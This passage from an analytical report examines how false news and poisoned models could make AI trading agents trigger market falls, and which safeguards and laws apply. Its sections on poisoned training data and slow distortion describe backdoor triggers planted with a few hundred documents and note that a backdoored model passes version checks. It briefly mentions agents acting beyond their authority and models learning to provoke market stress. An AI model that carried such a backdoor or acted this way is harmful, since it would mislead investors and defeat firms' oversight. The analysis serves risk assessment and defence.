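A crash therefore requires g to be close to 1, but Hofweber and colleagues do not estimate g. Stop-loss orders, investors who have to repay loans and models that expect a falling price to keep falling all raise g, while buyers who think the shares are now underpriced lower it. A model's time horizon also matters, because a model that predicts a fall over the next five minutes gives its owner a reason to sell now but also to buy back soon afterwards.

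The White House hoax of 2013 set off automated selling, but the market fell by only about 0.9 percent before it recovered. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that AP and the White House quickly denied that story, whereas the attack they describe involves no story to deny. The models' predictions would also come true, so investors might conclude that the fall was justified. But the lack of a story also works against the attacker, because investors who look at company profits would find no bad news, and some of them would see an opportunity to buy.

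Hofweber and colleagues accept that nobody can predict whether the fall would be a momentary dip or the start of a recession. They think an attack on a single company would be easier and perhaps more likely, because an attacker could profit by betting against its shares beforehand.

### Poisoned training data

So far, this argument has covered only models that have finished learning. The most detailed analysis of poisoning a trading model comes from F-Secure, the company behind the SHERPA scenarios. In *Threat analysis of a reinforcement learning trading algorithm*, Patel (2021) describes his colleague Samuel Marchal's study of FLEXIMAREX, a prototype electricity market. There, households and companies can sell a promise to use more or less power at a certain time. Bots that learn by trial and reward trade for them.

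An untrained bot makes many bad trades, so the developers planned to train the bots on historical data and in a simulated market before releasing them. An attacker who tampered with the simulation could teach the bots a bad strategy by changing the prices they see or the rewards they receive for their trades. Patel calls this tampering data poisoning if the simulation generates data for further training. The bots also keep learning after their release, so an attacker could mislead them then too.

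The damage depends mainly on how many bots are affected. According to Patel, an attacker might manipulate prices or hold one household to ransom by misleading a single bot. Overloading the power grid would require many bots in one region to buy electricity at the same time. The developers planned to supply trained bots by subscription, so a fault introduced before release could reach many customers at once.

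F-Secure did not carry out any of these attacks. Patel points out that an attacker could pursue the same aims by feeding false information to a bot that has already been trained. The analysis identifies weak points but does not show that poisoning is the easiest way to exploit them.

The most relevant experiment for trading agents built on language models is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, although it did not involve trading. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size they tested. These documents made up about 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text, but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

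If a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, training a model on more text offers little protection. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they learn from more text. Almost anyone could write 250 documents, but getting them into a particular company's training data is harder.

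The backdoor only made the model produce meaningless text when the trigger appeared. A trading agent with this backdoor would probably place an invalid order or none, so it would stop trading rather than sell its shares. If many agents stopped at once, the loss of buyers could still make a fall in prices worse. A backdoor that makes an agent sell at the right moment is more complicated, and it would also have to survive the later training that turns a language model into a useful assistant. The experiment doesn't show how many poisoned documents that would take, or whether the result holds for the much larger models that companies now sell.

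Someone who had planted such a backdoor could use a single news item to trigger it in many trading agents at once, if they all used the same poisoned model. A phrase in a widely distributed item could reach thousands of agents within seconds, whereas a drone's trigger has to be in front of its camera. Nobody has published a test of this kind of attack.

### Did poisoning cause trading anomalies in March 2025?

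If one published claim is true, poisoned trading models are already a danger. *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, a June 2026 article from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that several Western financial institutions detected unusual algorithmic trading in March 2025. It says these events suggested "poisoning" attacks that had subtly altered data inputs and market signals.

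The article gives no evidence for this. It names no institution, market or security, gives no date more specific than the month, and says that the details "remain confidential". No bank, exchange or regulator appears to have publicly confirmed the episode by early December 2026. The article first describes the trading events as "suggesting" an attack, but in the next sentence it treats the episode as proof that attacks on financial models are now a form of warfare.

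Nehemya and colleagues note that anomalies are common in high-frequency trading because of software bugs, mistaken orders and other causes. To identify an attack, investigators would have to find the altered data and show that someone had changed it deliberately.

Even if the account is accurate, the article's wording doesn't establish that anyone corrupted training data. Altered "data inputs and market signals" could equally have misled models trained on sound data. The article also says that a single set of imperceptible changes can fool trading models, even when the attacker doesn't know how they work. This closely matches the result of Nehemya and colleagues, who worked in a laboratory and altered the inputs of models that were already trained.

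The Bank of England published its assessment of AI on 9 April 2025, weeks after the supposed attacks, and described data poisoning as something attackers might do. This is weak evidence against the claim, since the Bank might not have known about a confidential incident or might have chosen not to mention it. But the claim shouldn't count as a known case of poisoning until someone publishes the details.

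### Herding without an attacker

The Bank of England's main concern about trading models is that they will react to the same event in the same way, a form of herding that can happen without an attacker. Its 2025 assessment considered firms that have borrowed to buy similar investments. When prices fall, these firms may all have to sell quickly to repay their loans, which lowers prices further. Each firm may be managing its own risk sensibly without accounting for the effect of others doing the same. In the simple model above, this would increase g.

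The Bank also warned that a model could learn that it earns more when markets are under stress and then act to make stress more likely. But it also said that AI might help firms avoid being unprepared for falling prices, and that investment managers might use it to offer more varied portfolios, which would make their trades less alike.

Officials have become more concerned since then. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that risks from AI are likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms expand their use of advanced systems. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that in April, Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden told members of parliament that the Bank was testing for herding that could amplify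 selloffs. She was responding to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of waiting to see what would happen.

In June, Breeden said agents "could amplify volatility in stress" if they all responded in the same way to similar prompts (The Business Times, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*, 2026). In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents might also collude or threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026).

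The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, says that AI agents have become more sophisticated and that recent incidents have shown how difficult they are to control, both individually and when they interact. It also says that common technologies and providers are connecting financial firms more closely. But the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of AI agents limited in the most important financial functions, according to Business Quarter.

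There is little experimental evidence on whether agents would herd. The three newer agents that Wang and Saxena tested in September used models from different companies, yet all three sold all their shares after the same fabricated headline. Agents that use different models may therefore still react the same way. However, selling after very bad news is reasonable if the news is true, and a few agents in separate accounts can't show how a whole market would behave.

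The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running a more direct test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) studies AI agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market. Such a simulation could measure how much selling by some agents leads others to sell, a figure the Black Tuesday argument lacks.

### How many agents would it take?

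A rough calculation shows how large a coordinated mistake would have to be. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, one false report of good news led an agent to buy about $16,000 of stock. The calculation assumes that a false report of bad news would make every affected agent sell the same amount. In June 2026, investors traded an average of $1.29 trillion of US shares a day, according to Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* (2026), or about $3.3 billion a minute over a regular trading day of six and a half hours.

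| Agents misled | Total sales | Share of a day's US trading | Time the market takes to trade this much on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $160 million | 0.01% | 3 seconds |
| 150,000 | $2.4 billion | 0.19% | 44 seconds |
| 1 million | $16 billion | 1.2% | 5 minutes |
| 10 million | $160 billion | 12% | 48 minutes |

The second row matches the number of accounts with AI agents that Robinhood had reported by September. If they all sold at once, their sales would total less than the whole market normally trades in a minute. June was a record month, helped by the expiry of many derivatives and changes to a major share index. Using May's average of about $1.08 trillion instead would raise the percentages in the table by about a fifth.

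Some of the calculation's assumptions favor the attacker. Many agents would not see the false report or would not believe it, and an agent that owns only $2,000 of shares can't sell $16,000 worth unless it borrows the rest. But the average pace of trading is a poor guide to a panic. All the sales could arrive within seconds, when buyers may be cancelling their offers, and each fall in price could cause other investors to sell.

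Large funds could cause the same amount of selling with far fewer decisions. Sixteen funds that each sold $1 billion of shares would sell as much as a million of these retail agents. Market stability therefore depends much more on how much freedom such funds give their models than on how many people let an AI agent manage their savings.

Retail agents could do more damage to a single company. The 20 most actively traded shares in June together made up 6.5 percent of the value of all trading and averaged about $4.2 billion a day each. Sales of $2.4 billion would be more than half of a day's trading in one of those shares. For a smaller company with $100 million of trading a day, even 10,000 misled agents would try to sell more than is normally traded in a day.

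## What stops a false report from becoming a market panic?

Quick denials have done more than any trading rule to keep false reports from turning into panics. Exchanges can halt trading only after a much larger fall than the one in April 2013. Publishers and trading firms can stop a false report before it moves prices, but several of their safeguards take time, and a trader who waits may lose money if the report is true.

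### At the source

The 2013 hoax probably began with a stolen password. Twitter didn't introduce two-factor login, which also requires a code from a second device, until a month later. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, saw a notable rise in account takeovers at brokers over the past year, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Criminals increasingly steal the logins of brokers' representatives, which give access to every account the representative handles, and use them to push up the prices of small companies' shares, which doesn't require a false report.

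A publisher can make its news verifiable by signing each item digitally. Its computer combines the item's hash with a secret key to produce a signature, which anyone can check with a matching public key. The check fails if someone changes a word or publishes without the secret key. Checking takes far less than a second, so it barely slows a trading program. But a program that accepts only signed items will ignore true reports from eyewitnesses and small outlets.

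A digital signature proves who published a statement, but not that the statement is true. It would have exposed the fake Bloomberg account that spread the Pentagon photograph in 2023, and also the White House hoax if AP had kept its signing key separate from its Twitter account. It would not have helped with the 2026 tanker post, which came from the energy secretary's real account, or with the 2025 tariff headline, which Reuters repeated.

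### At the trading firm

A firm can wait to act on a report until an independent outlet confirms it. This works only if the outlets learned of the event separately, and in 2025 CNBC and Reuters had not. Wang and Saxena consider confirmation from separate feeds a stronger defence than having several AI analysts read the same feed, but they did not test this, and they note that confirmation takes time, which traders have little of.

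A firm's own interest may not favour waiting. Suppose it gains 0.5 percent by selling at once on true bad news, and loses 0.5 percent when it sells on a false report and buys back after the denial. If a share f of such reports is false, and waiting earns nothing, its average gain from selling at once is

0.5 × (1 − f) − 0.5 × f = 0.5 × (1 − 2f) percent

This is positive whenever f is below one half. A firm that considers only its own profit will therefore sell without confirmation if fewer than half of these reports are false, even though its sales lower the price for everyone else.

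Limits on orders cause much less delay, because a computer can check an order almost instantly. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes five controls that firms must apply before an algorithmic order reaches an exchange. A price collar rejects an order priced too far from the market. The others cap an order's value, cap its number of shares, limit how many messages a program sends, and stop a program that keeps repeating a trade. These are "hard blocks", which traders must not be able to override alone. ESMA also strongly recommends "soft blocks", which warn the trader at a lower threshold. The caps have to cover the whole order as well as the slices a program divides it into, because otherwise the program could sell any amount in small pieces.

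These controls catch typing errors and runaway software well, but an order from a misled agent may involve neither. If a false report misled thousands of retail agents at once, each of their orders could pass every check, however large the total. The controls would do more to slow a large fund. With a cap of $50 million per order, a program selling $1 billion of shares would need 20 orders, and the limit on repeated trades could stop it before the last one.

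ESMA and national regulators examined these controls in 2024, after a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had the controls, but their practices differed and were "not always robust".

A kill switch lets staff stop a program and cancel its waiting orders. ESMA expects firms that use outside software to be able to stop it without the supplier's consent. Having the switch doesn't slow trading, but someone has to notice the problem before using it, and in 2013 the whole fall took about two minutes. Using it can also harm the market while protecting the firm, because the cancelled orders may include offers to buy.

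Human review is the slowest of these safeguards. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), Robinhood's customers can review each trade before their AI agent places it, or let the agent trade without asking. After the false report in 2013, a customer who took ten minutes to answer would have found that the market had recovered and the report had been denied. But that delay would also make the agent useless for trading on breaking news, so the customers most exposed to false reports have the strongest reason to turn review off.

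### At the exchange

US exchanges stop all trading in shares and share options when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. The table gives the thresholds and applies them to the day of the White House hoax, when the previous day's close was 1,562.50. The thresholds come from *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and FINRA.

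| Fall from the previous close | What happens | Index level that would have triggered it on 23 April 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later | 1,453 |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception | 1,359 |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | 1,250 |

The hoax took the index from about 1,578 to 1,563, a loss of 15 points, or about 0.9 percent. The index would have had to lose 125 points, more than eight times as much, to reach the first threshold. The exchanges measure declines from the previous close, and because shares had risen that morning, the index was still slightly above that level at its lowest.

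Market-wide circuit breakers respond only to falls, so the rise in prices after the 2025 tariff headline could not have triggered a halt. At night, a false report would affect futures before most shares. In October 2020, CME, the exchange for S&P 500 futures, widened its overnight price limit from 5 to 7 percent and added a 3.5 percent limit for sudden moves.

A false report about one company is more likely to trigger "limit up-limit down", a system of price bands for individual stocks. The exchanges average a share's price over the previous five minutes and allow no trades outside a band around that average.

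| Share price | Band for large companies | Band for most other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% either way | 20% either way |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

If sellers are still offering shares at the lower edge of the band after 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. For large companies, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day. These pauses are more common than market-wide halts because individual shares move more than an index (tastylive, *Stock market circuit breakers explained*).

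The bands also stop falls that happen too fast for any person to react. *Too Fast for the Market* (O'Rourke, 2013) describes how shares in the software maker Symantec lost 11 percent in three seconds, a few days after the White House hoax. With a 5 percent band, nobody could have sold the shares at that price until the average had come down or a pause had ended. O'Rourke cautions that circuit breakers reduce the damage from such crashes but don't prevent it. An investor whose stop-loss order sells near the bottom of the band still takes a loss if the price then recovers.

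### Can a halt speed up the selling?

Investors can't sell during a trading halt, so some may sell early when they expect one. Their sales push the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt, which gives others a reason to sell quickly too. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, compared a mathematical model of a market with a circuit breaker to the same market without one. With the breaker, prices swung more sharply as they neared the threshold. The researchers found the pattern the model predicted in S&P 500 futures trading from 2013 to 2020, with larger swings, more trading and a greater chance of steep drops near the threshold. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen said a breaker "could backfire" if regulators set it too tightly.

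China's experience supports him. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker with a first threshold of 5 percent. It stopped trading on two of its first four days, and regulators quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that individual share prices were drawn more strongly towards their upper limits when a market-wide halt was close, by one measure six times as strongly. But that result is weak evidence about panics because it comes from a small group of shares and concerns limits on rises.

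Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the exchanges. Their trade body, the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), studied the four US halts of March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that traders tended to hold back just before them. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Both bodies were judging rules that exchanges operate, but *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) provides independent support. It found that trading calmed down as single shares approached their daily limits, especially the lower one. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits in the Chinese Stock Markets* (2015) reports no consensus among earlier studies. In Taiwan, for example, prices sped up towards the upper limit, but the evidence that they did so towards the lower one was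 weak.

Neither side has a clean test of the US rules. Prices swing more in any steep fall, so the futures data alone can't show that the breaker caused the swings. The four halts are a tiny sample, and three began within six minutes of the market's opening. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the opening, so traders had no time to hurry or hold back. Only the halt on 18 March followed a long decline during the trading day.

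The dispute matters little for a false report about the whole market unless the fall gets much closer to 7 percent than it did in 2013. It matters more for a single company, because a shocking report can easily move its share price by 5 percent. A halt is also more likely to work against a false report than it was in March 2020, because a false report can be denied during a 15-minute halt. On 12 and 16 March 2020, the market fell further after trading resumed because the news about the pandemic was true.

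### Who is legally responsible?

US, UK and EU law all forbid planting false news to manipulate a market, but they require different states of mind. A US rule for commodities and futures, which LexBlog describes, covers intentional or reckless deceptive schemes. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation also covers people who spread false information when they should have known it was false. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU and can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

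Someone who made up a report of an explosion to make shares fall would break the law in all three places. Honest mistakes, like those behind the false reports of 2025 and 2026, are harder to punish in the United States than in the EU, where the test is whether the person should have checked. These laws are unlikely to deter a hostile government or hackers it protects.

A firm whose software trades on a false report usually hasn't manipulated the market, because nobody at the firm meant to deceive anyone. The rules on algorithmic trading apply instead. According to ESMA, an EU investment firm stays fully responsible for its trading algorithms even when it buys them from another company. The rules still apply when a trader approves each order, if a program chose the price, size or timing. The EU's AI Act adds little, because it does not currently class trading software as high-risk.

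The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have risk controls. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* identifies this requirement as Rule 15c3-5. The rule is mainly meant to stop orders that are mistaken or exceed a customer's credit, so a broker could comply with it and still pass on thousands of sell orders based on a false report.

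Responsibility for trades is least clear when a broker lets customers connect their own AI agents. Robinhood lets each agent trade only in a separate account, so the agent can lose only the money the customer puts there, although it can see the customer's other accounts. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for every trade. LexBlog argues that this contract doesn't settle whether regulators could hold the broker or the agent's developer liable. US law on market manipulation is also written for people who act with intent, and it is uncertain whose intent counts when an agent places and cancels orders by its own logic.

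EU guidance is stricter for brokers that give clients direct electronic access to an exchange. These brokers must apply their own controls to every client order, separate from any the client uses, and make sure clients follow the rules. It isn't clear that the stricter guidance covers an ordinary retail app, where the broker handles the order on its way to the exchange.

### What regulators did in 2026

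US regulators mostly offered advice on AI agents in 2026 and made no rules specific to them. On 27 January, FINRA published observations on agents in finance, including the risk that they act beyond their authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* says the observations create no new requirements and existing rules still apply. Britain's competition authority issued guidance in March on agents that deal with consumers. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) says the guidance stressed transparency and human oversight.

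In his speech *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins acknowledged that errors "could propagate at an alarming speed" if many firms adopted the same tools. But he also said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use and that firms remain responsible for the results.

In a letter to Atkins dated 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats asked whether the SEC had required limits on the size of agents' orders or positions. They also asked whether it had studied herding, and whether it had assessed the risk that agents would act on manipulated information or social media rumours. They requested answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports finding no public reply by 13 August.

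FINRA's advice became more specific on 7 December, when it published its oversight report for 2027. The practices it suggested for brokerage firms' own agents included detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, Almazora reports. The last suggestion is awkward for brokers that now sell services letting customers' agents place orders, because following it would mean keeping their own agents away from trading systems.

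### Slow distortion

Most of these safeguards respond to sudden changes, so a patient attacker could avoid them. If misleading posts or a poisoned model lowered a share's price by 0.02 percent a day, the price would fall about 5 percent over 250 trading days, and no single day would look unusual. A price band can miss even a fairly quick decline. A share that fell by 1 percent a minute would stay about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, inside a 5 percent band, and could lose 26 percent in half an hour without triggering a pause.

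Price collars have the same weakness, because they compare an order with a market price that is already distorted. A kill switch helps only after someone notices a problem. Checking other outlets helps when there is a specific claim to confirm, such as an explosion, but a campaign of mildly gloomy posts may not contain one. Requiring news to be signed would help more, because a program that ignored unsigned posts would also ignore the campaign.

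The best protection against slow distortion is to check the data and the model regularly. Provenance records can show when false items entered a training archive and which models were trained on them. ESMA recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model or replace a data feed, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. To guard against this, a firm could score the same few thousand old news items with every new version and compare the results with those of the first version as well as the previous one. This would reveal a steady drift towards more negative scores even if each step was tiny.

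A model with a backdoor would pass that comparison because the old items would not contain the trigger. Once the trigger appeared in the news, the model might sell everything at once. The caps on orders and the exchange's trading halts could then limit the damage.
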